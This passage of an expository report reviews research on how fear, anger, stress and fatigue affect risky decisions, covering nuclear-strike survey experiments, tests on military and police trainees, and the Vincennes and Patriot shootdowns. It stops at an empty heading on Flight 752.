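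That analysis combined experiments that frightened people with studies of people who were already fearful or anxious. In *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers (2022) limited their analysis to 28 experiments on incidental emotion. Anger increased risk taking, but they found no evidence that fear reduced it. The contrast suggests that a fearful temperament goes with caution more reliably than a passing fright causes it.

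Mayiwar and Björklund (2021), in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, found a similar contrast across three preregistered studies. In the two that measured temperament, fearful people took fewer risks, but only if they did not habitually step back from events or had imagined the decision as close at hand. In the third, which induced fear and anger, neither emotion changed how much risk people took. Even the better-supported effect of anger may therefore depend on the method and the task. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, note that results have been more complicated in experiments with real money than in those with hypothetical choices.

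Almost all of this evidence concerns incidental emotion or temperament, not integral emotion such as an officer's fear of a missile on the screen. The terrorism experiments come closer, but their participants gave opinions from home and had no decision to make.

### Choosing a nuclear strike

Slovic and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online about the use of nuclear weapons for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in June. They used a scenario that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had designed to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks the United States in response to sanctions, and the two countries fight a costly ground war that the United States expects to win. US leaders consider dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war sooner. Respondents said whether they preferred the strike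 or the ground war.

The researchers ran fourteen separate surveys, each with about 200 to 250 people. The surveys covered seven scenarios, each presented once with a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and once with a strike that would kill 2 million. In five scenarios, continuing the ground war would kill 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American troops, and the strike would save them all. In the sixth, the strike would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. The seventh gave no number of American deaths and mentioned only political opposition to the war at home.

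Roughly 70% of all choices were for the ground war. Support for a strike rose with the number of troops at risk:

| Civilians the strike would kill | Support with no troop deaths mentioned | Support with 40,000 troop deaths expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 million | 14.8% | 35.9% |

Even when only 100 troops were at risk, more than a fifth of respondents chose a strike, which would kill at least a thousand civilians for each soldier it saved. The rise from the lowest figures is slightly less certain than the rest, because the researchers ran the surveys without troop numbers about a month after the others.

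These percentages alone do not show that anyone decided badly. Many people find it abhorrent to be willing to kill 100,000 foreign civilians to save 40,000 soldiers, but the quality of a decision depends partly on the decider's own aims. Inconsistency is better evidence of poor judgement, because it shows people failing by their own standards.

### Too much feeling and too little

Slovic and colleagues explain the choices partly by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by the feelings they arouse rather than by working out the likely consequences. Dread of the bomb counts against a strike, while anger at Iran or protectiveness towards the troops counts in its favour.

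Psychic numbing means that each additional death adds less feeling than the one before, and in some cases total concern may even fall. As an invented example, if distress grew with the square root of the number of deaths, 2 million deaths would feel about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000, although there are 20 times as many victims. In the surveys, support for a strike fell by only four percentage points, from 31.6% to 27.6%, when the number of civilians it would kill rose from 100,000 to 2 million.

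The same rule predicts that people will value saving 8,000 soldiers less when more soldiers are in danger. Cutting deaths from 8,000 to zero would remove about 89 units of distress, while cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000 would remove only about 32. As Slovic and colleagues had predicted, respondents were less willing to use the bomb in the second case. Numbing may explain this, but respondents may also have thought that a strike that left 12,000 soldiers to die was a less effective way to end the war.

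Numbing complicates the claim that emotion spoils such decisions. A respondent who felt the civilians' deaths in proportion to their number would find the larger strike far harder to choose than the smaller one. Calming a numbed respondent would not supply that feeling. Slovic and colleagues recommend using simulations and stories of what nuclear weapons do to make the harm more vivid to decision-makers, which would make them feel more for the victims.

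Emotions other than anger can also increase support for a strike. In all ten surveys where a strike would save all of a stated number of troops, more women than men supported it. When the scenario did not mention troop deaths, more men did. The researchers attribute women's greater support to a wish to protect the soldiers. If they are right, some of the support for killing civilians came from concern for those soldiers.

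### How the list of options changes the choice

Later in the survey, every respondent chose again from three options: the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill 2 million. Marketing researchers have found that an inferior product can make the one beside it more attractive, which they call the decoy effect. Slovic and colleagues expected the larger strike to do the same for the smaller one.

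| Strike that respondents saw first | Support for it alone | Support for either strike with all three options | Of which, the smaller strike | Of which, the larger strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

Adding the larger strike had almost no effect on total support. Some people who had chosen the smaller strike switched to the larger one, and others went back to the ground war, apparently because seeing the two death tolls together made them more aware of how many people would die.

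Adding the smaller strike had a much bigger effect. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One described it as "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues take this as evidence that comparison can make a nuclear attack seem acceptable, but part of the increase can be explained without bias, because a person can consistently reject killing 2 million civilians to save the troops and accept killing 100,000.

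Comparing the two groups' final choices avoids this problem, because by then everyone had the same three options. Of those who had started with the larger strike, 40.0% chose a nuclear attack, compared with 32.2% of those who had started with the smaller one. The order of the options should not matter, but it shifted support by nearly eight points. Officers who brief a president could unintentionally have the same influence by describing the most destructive plan first.

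### Punishment and anger

The wish to punish was closely linked to support for a strike. Respondents scored one point for each of eight statements they agreed with, including support for the death penalty and the view that some people deserve to suffer. People who scored five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who scored zero or one. More than 40% of the high scorers would use the bomb to save just 100 soldiers.

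Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5% to 20.6%), but among people who scored high on the punitiveness index, support was almost identical (46.9% and 46.7%). Slovic and colleagues conclude that the party difference is mostly a difference in punitiveness. That conclusion is hard to test because their index also includes items on gun rights, abortion, border closure and Confederate monuments, which measure political identity as well as punitiveness. Only 2.2% of Republicans had low scores, compared with 57.5% of Democrats.

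A punitive outlook is also different from being angry at the moment of choice. Some people who chose the larger strike expressed anger in their comments, and one wrote "End your enemies, once and for all". But the researchers didn't try to make anyone angry, so they can't say how many of these people would have chosen differently in a calmer mood. Wayne's experiment did induce anger and found that it strengthened the wish to punish, but participants were considering conventional responses to a terrorist attack. None of the experiments discussed here made people angry and then asked them to decide on a nuclear strike. A readiness for revenge is also not wholly a flaw in a leader, since an enemy's fear of it may help deter an attack.

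The respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, balanced between the political parties, who knew that nobody would die whatever they chose. None of them answered as a commander, and they had no deadline or advisers. The scenario also told them how many people each option would kill, which a real president would have to guess.

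## Are trained soldiers and commanders affected too, and does training help?

Stress, exhaustion and fear impair trained people too. In some field studies, their performance fell far more than that of students in the laboratory, probably because the conditions were much harsher. Researchers can't put people into combat for an experiment, so most of this evidence comes from gruelling training courses, simulators and surveys.

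### Three days without sleep

Trainees for the US Navy SEALs, a special operations force, go through a "Hell Week" of round-the-clock exertion with very little sleep. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance*, tested 68 trainees before Hell Week and again about 73 hours into it. When watching a screen for occasional targets, the trainees detected 90% of them when rested and 53% during Hell Week. False alarms rose from about 17 per test to 49. By the next morning false alarms had reached 149, while the share of targets they detected had not changed significantly.

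Because hits fell while false alarms rose, sensitivity must have fallen. Part of the rise in false alarms comes from the scoring, because the tired trainees were slower and a response more than two seconds after a target counted as a false alarm. But the test had only 20 targets, so late responses can explain at most nine or ten of the 49 false alarms. The threshold may have moved as well, but we can't calculate c because a continuous watch has no separate harmless events to count.

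The trainees also shot worse. Their shots spread more than twice as widely and they missed 17.5% of the targets, although they took about 50% longer to aim. All these averages include the roughly three-quarters of trainees who had taken caffeine about an hour earlier, so performance would probably have declined more without it.

Experience did not prevent the decline. *The fog of war*, from the same Army research programme, compared SEAL trainees with officers of the Rangers, an elite Army unit, who had served nine years on average. Every ability tested, from reaction time to logical reasoning, got much worse in both groups during combat-like exercises. The researchers judged the losses greater than those typical of alcohol intoxication. However, the computer tests measured general abilities, and the officers' experience might have helped them more with military decisions.

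The Hell Week trainees were short of sleep, physically exhausted and under stress all at once, so their results are a better guide to the third day of a crisis than to a destroyer crew's first seconds under attack. *Understanding stressors in combination* cites research on survival training in which going without sleep harmed thinking more than going without food. Some field studies find no harm. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers* describes US Army basic training in which parts of recruits' reasoning, memory and vigilance improved.

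### Faces from an interrogation

US military survival schools prepare people for capture with a mock prison camp. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) describes the interrogation at one Navy school. The student spends about 30 minutes alone with an instructor in a lighted room and has to keep eye contact. The instructor may slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. Students' stress hormones rise higher than those of pilots landing on an aircraft carrier at night for the first time.

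An earlier study, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues' *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered* (2004), tested whether people could recognise their captors after such treatment. The participants were 509 Navy and Marine personnel on a survival course, some of whose sessions were much more stressful than others. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New resource study finds high risk of error in eyewitness identification* gives the results of tests a day later:

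| Test | Correct after high stress | Correct after low stress |
|---|---|---|
| Line-up | 30% | 62% |
| Photographs shown one at a time | 49% | 76% |

Nearly seven in ten of the high-stress group made mistaken identifications. In the low-stress group, at most 38% could have done so in the line-up, because the other 62% were right. If the summary counts only people who picked the wrong person as mistaken, then sensitivity fell, because if stress had only made people reluctant to choose, there would have been fewer wrong picks as well as fewer right ones.

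The 2013 experiment, with 861 trainees, found that these memories were also easy to alter. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher showed some of them a photograph of another man while asking how the interrogator had treated them. In some conditions, more than half of those who saw a misleading photograph later identified the wrong person as their interrogator.

These studies tested memory, so they bear more on what a crew member reports afterwards than on how well he reads a radar screen at the time. Even for memory, *Correcting myths about stress and memory* argues that the research supports no strong general conclusion, because the effect of stress depends on so many conditions. It does find strong agreement among experts against the popular belief that acute stress affects police officers less than other people. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* surveyed 73 memory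 researchers, and 94.6% of the eyewitness specialists and 80.6% of those who study basic memory processes agreed that very high stress makes testimony less accurate.

### Police officers under fire

Shooting tests give the clearest evidence of a moving threshold because they include harmless suspects as well as armed ones. In *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans had 36 police officers respond to films of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired or surrendered. In the high-anxiety condition, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter article about the experiment, reports that officers shot about 12% of the surrendering suspects with the cannon off and about 18% with it on. With the cannon on, they also fired sooner at armed suspects, and less accurately.

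The researchers concluded that anxiety biased officers towards shooting. Eye trackers showed almost no change in where officers looked. Mistaken shots came about a tenth of a second sooner than correct ones, so officers were probably firing before they had seen what the suspect was holding.

A small loss of sensitivity is harder to rule out. Suppose officers shot 98% of armed suspects with the cannon off, and false alarms rose from 12% to 18% with it on. If the officers had only lowered their threshold for shooting, hits would have risen to 99%. If hits stayed at 98%, d′ would have fallen from about 3.2 to 3.0. Telling the two explanations apart would therefore require detecting a difference of one percentage point in hits.

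*Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* supports the threshold explanation. Officers faced an approaching attacker who carried either a plastic knife or an electric one. They fired earlier when the knife was electric, but their estimates of the attacker's distance did not change. The effect disappeared when officers only said when they would shoot. Surveys that ask people what they would do, including those on nuclear strikes, could miss a similar effect.

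Fear doesn't always make people shoot early. A separate study of police cadets, also called *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, cites research on real confrontations in which Norwegian officers tended to hold their fire until the suspect attacked. Rules and custom may therefore matter as much as fear. In Philadelphia, misperceived threats accounted for 49% of police shootings of unarmed people between 2007 and 2014, according to *Applying the Theory of Constructed Emotion to Police Decision Making*. Those data exclude cases in which officers held their fire, so they can't show where the threshold for shooting lay.

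In simulated shooting decisions that Park and Judd describe in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, police officers were faster and more accurate than untrained civilians. The civilians also set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets than white ones, but the officers did not.

### Anger and the treatment of civilians in Iraq

The US Army regularly sent a Mental Health Advisory Team to survey its troops in Iraq. In 2006, at the request of commanders there, the team asked about ethics for the first time (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, said that soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were "nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants" as those who reported little anger (Los Angeles Times, *Long tours in Iraq may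 be a minefield for mental health*). The roboticist Ronald Arkin later used the surveys to argue for autonomous weapons.

Among the soldiers, 37% said they had insulted or cursed civilians, 13% that they had damaged property unnecessarily and 6% that they had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily. A survey of 2,195 soldiers in 2007 found nearly the same rates.

All of this data is self-reported. Soldiers decided for themselves what had been "necessary", and some may have kept quiet for fear of punishment. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, one official said that troops who had thoughts of mistreating civilians did not act on them, which seems inconsistent with the 6% who said they had hit or kicked someone.

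Heavy fighting may also explain the link with anger, since it makes people angry and can put them among civilians more often. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, found a similar pattern with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in one brigade. Soldiers with symptoms of PTSD had about four times the odds of having damaged property or hit civilians, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other factors such as rank and depression. Combat exposure still predicted mistreatment. Each extra point on a 45-point scale was associated with about 7% higher odds. At that rate, the odds would double over 11 points, which is roughly the gap between soldiers who were often outside the base and the rest.

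Only 28 soldiers in that analysis reported mistreatment, so these estimates are imprecise. The analysis did not include anger as a factor, so it is unclear whether angry soldiers behaved worse because of their anger or because of what they had been through. The surveys also do not measure sensitivity or thresholds, because kicking a prisoner does not involve mistaking him for a threat.

### When experience makes fast decisions good

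The psychologist Gary Klein has argued that experienced commanders often choose well under pressure without weighing alternatives. Klein began studying fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options, even when lives were at stake. In his explanation, called recognition-primed decision-making, a commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, which brings to mind what to watch for, what should happen next and which action usually works. The commander then imagines taking that action in the current situation. If he expects it to work, he does it, and if not, he adapts it or considers another. When events contradict his expectations, he has reason to suspect he has misread the situation.

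Deciding this way uses little working memory, which acute stress impairs, so it should hold up better under stress than carefully comparing options.

The reliability of recognition depends on the experience behind it. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting recognition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what follows, and people must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders get this kind of practice because they attend many fires and soon find out whether they were right.

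Missile attack meets these conditions poorly. Most officers never experience one, the enemy has good reason to disguise it, and exercises can teach only the patterns their designers included. The Carney's crew, after months of real attacks, may have come closer to these conditions than most. Every nuclear alarm so far has been false, so warning officers can learn from experience only what a false alarm looks like. An officer who recognises the wrong pattern may be as quick and confident as one who recognises the right one, and scenario fulfilment could begin with such a mistake.

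Much of the evidence for good intuition also comes from asking people about their decisions afterwards. Harris, Eccles and colleagues (2016), in *‘Gun! Gun! Gun!’*, collected police officers' delayed accounts of events in which they faced death. No experiment could ethically recreate such events, but the accounts depend on memories formed under extreme stress, which the survival-school studies give reason to doubt.

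### Practising under stress

In stress-exposure training, instructors usually start by explaining how stress affects the body and judgement. Trainees then learn ways to cope, and practise their actual task while instructors gradually add stress.

A small experiment suggests that training under threat helps. In *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011), 27 police officers shot at an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges. At first, all the officers were less accurate when the opponent could return fire. After one group had trained this way, its accuracy no longer fell under threat. But the experiment did not test whether officers chose the right person to shoot. Training in which the opponent always attacks could even make that choice worse by teaching officers to expect an attack.

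In the cadet study, training in where to look improved decisions about whether to fire in live-fire scenarios. That fits a finding in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, that elite officers increasingly fixed their gaze on the object in a suspect's hand before shooting correctly. Such training should raise sensitivity by giving people better evidence. It may do less about the problem in the cannon experiment, where anxious officers looked in the right places but still fired early.

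The US Navy's largest effort was TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), which it set up after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Psychologists in the programme trained the teams who track and identify contacts on warships to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, and to review their own mistakes after each exercise. They also designed displays that set out the evidence for and against each reading of a contact, which is a direct remedy for scenario fulfilment.

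TADMUS researchers reported that trained crews worked together better and made better decisions in simulated engagements. A simulator's designers know which contacts are hostile, so they can score every decision. But a simulator can't recreate the fear of a real missile, and real engagements are too rare and varied to show whether trained crews make fewer mistakes in them.

### Teaching soldiers how to treat civilians

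In response to the 2007 survey's results, an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command. Officers taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from war films such as *Platoon* to start discussions about looting, killing civilians and reporting comrades. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with surveys of 421 three to four months after it.

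| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be chance, but the other changes in the table are too large to be chance. If the training caused those changes, it improved soldiers' conduct without removing their anger or ending the fighting.

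The study can't establish what caused the improvement, because it had no untrained brigade for comparison. Warner and colleagues point out that soldiers in Iraq generally behaved worse the longer they stayed, which makes an improvement more striking. But the later months of the deployment may have been quieter, giving soldiers fewer occasions to mistreat anyone. Half of the soldiers in the first survey, three to four months into the deployment, had already been attacked or ambushed. In the second survey, at least six months later, the figure was 51%. It should have risen further if the fighting had continued at the same pace. Soldiers had also just heard from their own commanders which answers were right, which may have influenced their responses.

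### Rest, caffeine and selection

Rest is the obvious remedy for what happened to the SEAL trainees. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a study of 15 soldiers at the Army's Ranger School, a course that deprives students of sleep and food. Researchers tested them within two hours of the final exercise, after 48 hours' rest and about three and a half months later. Their scores improved, though only eight returned for the last test and practice may have contributed to the gains. Rules that guarantee sleep should therefore protect judgement in a long crisis, provided there are enough qualified people to take over the watch.

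Caffeine helps a little when soldiers can't get enough sleep. In the Hell Week tests, it improved trainees' vigilance and reaction times but made no detectable difference to their shooting. The benefit was greatest after an hour, and some of it lasted for eight hours. Based on these tests, Lieberman, Tharion and Shukitt-Hale (2002), in *Effects of caffeine, sleep loss, and stress on cognitive performance and mood*, recommend 200 milligrams, about two cups of coffee.

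Armed forces also use exhaustion to train and select soldiers. In Armed Forces Journal's *Losing sleep*, an officer who attended Ranger School argues that it teaches soldiers how much they can endure, but that lack of sleep makes it harder for them to learn anything else.

Screening might identify people who cope badly. In *Stress-induced deficits in working memory* (2006), soldiers who had a history of traumatic stress, or who already tended to feel detached from their surroundings, lost more of their mental ability under stress. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* links tactical decisions under stress to personality, resilience and aerobic fitness. Neither finding shows that an armed service could use such measures to choose better commanders.

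Selection has limits. The officers in the cannon experiment were less anxious by temperament than the general population, but they still shot more surrendering suspects when under threat. Military screening also does not apply to a president, whom voters choose for other reasons.

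## Why have military crews shot down the wrong aircraft?

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at a diving fighter. People often cite the case as an example of stress ruining judgement. It is unusually well documented because the ship's computers recorded what its radar detected, and investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's memories. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, both senior to him, endorsed his report but disagreed about which mistakes had mattered.

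### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track hundreds of aircraft at once. The ship had reached the Gulf in May, during the war between Iran and Iraq, and had not been in combat before that day. At 06:43 Greenwich time it began firing at Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft, on a scheduled trip to Dubai. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route passed almost directly over the ship.

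| Time | What the ship's recordings show (nautical miles) | What the crew did and reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Plane detected 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles away at 4,000 feet | First radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the plane turns away |
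| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; an operator reports that the plane is descending |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | More reports of falling altitude; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch; 13,500 feet when hit | Several operators later remember the plane at 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The plane climbed steadily until the first missile hit it. It stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor and never flew faster than about 385 knots.

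The crew reported a fighter because they matched a signal to the wrong aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders, which reply to a radar's query with a code. All aircraft can send Mode III codes, but only military aircraft send Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III throughout. The identification supervisor selected the plane on his console as it took off, but the area his equipment checked for replies did not move with the plane. That area stayed over the airport for about 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably replied. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor briefly saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The code did not appear again.

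Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and first heard of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment were falling off desks in the control room. When the plane reached 20 miles, he waited because it was not giving off a fighter's radar signals. According to Crist, the crew then told him that the plane was ignoring warnings, was not acting like an airliner, was sending a military code, and was descending and speeding up as it approached the ship. The reports of a military code and a descent were false. Crist estimates that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

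The correct altitude was available in the same room. The ship's radio warnings gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. But the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had one of these readouts in front of him. He passed on reports of a dive without checking them, and told investigators that he had no reason to doubt the people who made them.

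### Scenario fulfilment in practice

The recordings and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They advised him on the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on aircraft over an internal voice line. Drawing on their advice, Fogarty concluded that the petty officer had become convinced the plane was an F-14 and then seemed to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The report's term for this is "scenario fulfilment".

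Expectation can mislead a crew even if nobody misreads a number. Rogers fired partly because the plane was three or four miles off the centre of its corridor, and he had consistently seen airliners fly along the centre. The screen drew the 20-mile corridor as a single line, which would have made the plane look off course. The plane did not answer warnings, but its pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic control. It gave off no fighter radar signals, which should have counted against its being an F-14, but F-14s can fly with their radar off. Samuel Cox's *The fog of war*, a 2018 account from the Navy's history office that shares its title with the study of SEAL trainees, adds that a sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the plane was late. All of this was consistent with an airliner, but it also looked like an attack to people who already believed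 the plane was an F-14.

Not everyone shared that belief. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", the Navy's abbreviation for a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

The coordinator's reports of a dive are harder to explain, because his own console showed the plane climbing. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the plane's distance, which others took for its altitude, or may have mixed up the two numbers himself. He remembered giving reports at about 11, 10 and 9 miles. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have thought the plane was coming closer or losing height. Such a misunderstanding would be an ordinary communication error, though stress may have made it more likely.

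Some of the operators' memories of a dive may be of the plane falling into the sea after it was hit. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the plane did not descend to until 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

### Who blamed stress

Fogarty wrote that stress "may have played a major role". Crist went further, calling fatigue, combat, stress and tension the most reasonable explanation for the coordinator's behaviour. He also thought the last false report of a dive may have been pivotal.

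Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake" but doubted that it decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He thought the crew would probably have acted the same way if nobody had reported an F-14, because the plane would still have been a possible enemy, heading for them and not answering. He put more weight on the gunfight, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time.

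When the inquiry's report came out, Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told reporters only that stress had probably contributed to the failure to identify the plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Early newspaper stories had been less careful. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, published before the report, said the inquiry had found that stress caused the shootdown.

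Nobody had measured the crew's stress, so investigators inferred it from the conditions and people's behaviour. Witnesses said the coordinator was yelling by the end. A Navy camera crew was filming on the bridge that morning, and Cox writes that the footage shows cheering, shouting and a "football game atmosphere". That sounds more like excitement than fear, but the footage doesn't show how the people reading the consoles in the control room felt.

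### A reused number and missing checks

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, argues that Fogarty made too much of stress and supports Rogers's own explanation, which involves the numbers ships use to label aircraft. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. The frigate Sides, which was sharing data with it, labelled the same plane 4131. The computers matched both labels to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet that was descending more than 100 miles away. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the number and read out details of the wrong plane.

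The ship's recordings support part of this account. They include an entry at 06:52 for an aircraft labelled 4474, which was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Dotterway checked whether this could be the airliner by plotting altitude against distance. Without that entry, the two were almost perfectly correlated (−0.997), as they would be for one plane climbing steadily towards the ship, but including it weakened the correlation to −0.29. The identification supervisor also remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 knots, which is much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's.

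The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* objects that Rogers announced his intention to fire before the plane reached 20 miles, and that the A-6 did not appear on the ship's system until the plane was at that distance. The A-6 therefore can't explain his first announcement, but it could still explain his final decision, because he held fire at 20 miles. A bigger difficulty is that track number 4474 disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds after an operator looked it up, before the coordinator's last reports. The mix-up may have started the belief that the plane was diving, but it can't explain why the coordinator kept reporting a dive.

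Dotterway argues more broadly that the crew had no reliable way to catch an error. The officer who should have provided a second check on air reports was inexperienced. Rogers's air-warfare adviser also had to update headquarters by radio on both the plane and the gunboats. Headquarters had no live data link to check his reports against, and no aircraft was near enough to look at the plane.

These weaknesses would have been dangerous even with a calm crew. But the thesis did not measure stress either, and it relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in seeing the equipment blamed. Both explanations could also be true, since a stressed crew may be less likely to notice that a number has changed.

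### The ship that held its fire

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and its crew had much the same information. Its captain, David Carlson, had his crew point missile-guidance radar at the plane, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back. This one flew on, because airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such radar. Carlson decided it was not a threat.

Carlson had good reasons to feel less threatened, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the plane was not heading for it. We therefore can't simply conclude that he got it right because he was calmer than the captain who got it wrong.

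He had not recognised the airliner either. In his account to the U.S. Naval Institute, he accepted that the plane was an F-14 but thought it harmless because it was slow and climbing, gave off no radar signals, and belonged to a type that had never attacked a ship. According to Cox, however, he took it for an airliner. Some of his crew had worked out from its transponder code that it was a commercial flight, but he did not learn this until after the Vincennes had fired. By his own account, both captains had misidentified the plane in the same way but differed over how much evidence of an attack they needed.

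US policy had also encouraged captains to fire sooner. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US then revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Recent experience also gave crews reason to suspect that an unidentified aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners, although well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week.

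Carlson was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would fire, but did not object because he assumed the more advanced ship's crew had information he didn't. He later accepted some of the blame for this, and was also one of the Vincennes's harshest critics. *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) describes an article in which he wrote of the ship that restraint "was not her long suit" and that other officers called her "Robo Cruiser".

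After one of the gunboats fired a burst ahead of his helicopter, Rogers had chased them into Iranian waters, which Cox says was against standing orders. The Naval Institute's article argues that he left himself short of time by racing into the fight. The airliner would have taken off anyway, but a captain who was not fighting gunboats could have given it more attention. If that is right, his most damaging decision was to chase the gunboats, before anyone had seen the plane.

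### When the computer misidentified the aircraft

The Vincennes's Aegis computer system had the aircraft's correct altitude, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. But Aegis could not have identified the type of aircraft, because it could not distinguish large planes from small ones.

In 2003, the computers in US Army Patriot missile batteries misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles, and the batteries shot them down. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system classified it as a ballistic missile.

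The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad. The definition covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado matched it while descending to land. The Tornado's transponder did not respond to the battery's query, probably because of a fault. The battery crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little training in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

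In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about how the Army operated the Patriot. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which made sense against a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced few missiles and some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft. With so many aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare error was likely to bring one down. The board recommended giving operators more control.

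Nervous operators could have made the same mistakes, but the inquiries could explain them without assuming that anyone was nervous. How far automation bias explains the crews' actions depends on what else they could have known in the time they had. The Vincennes crew needed to check one another's reports against the computer, while the Patriot crews needed another source to check the computer itself.

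### Flight 752

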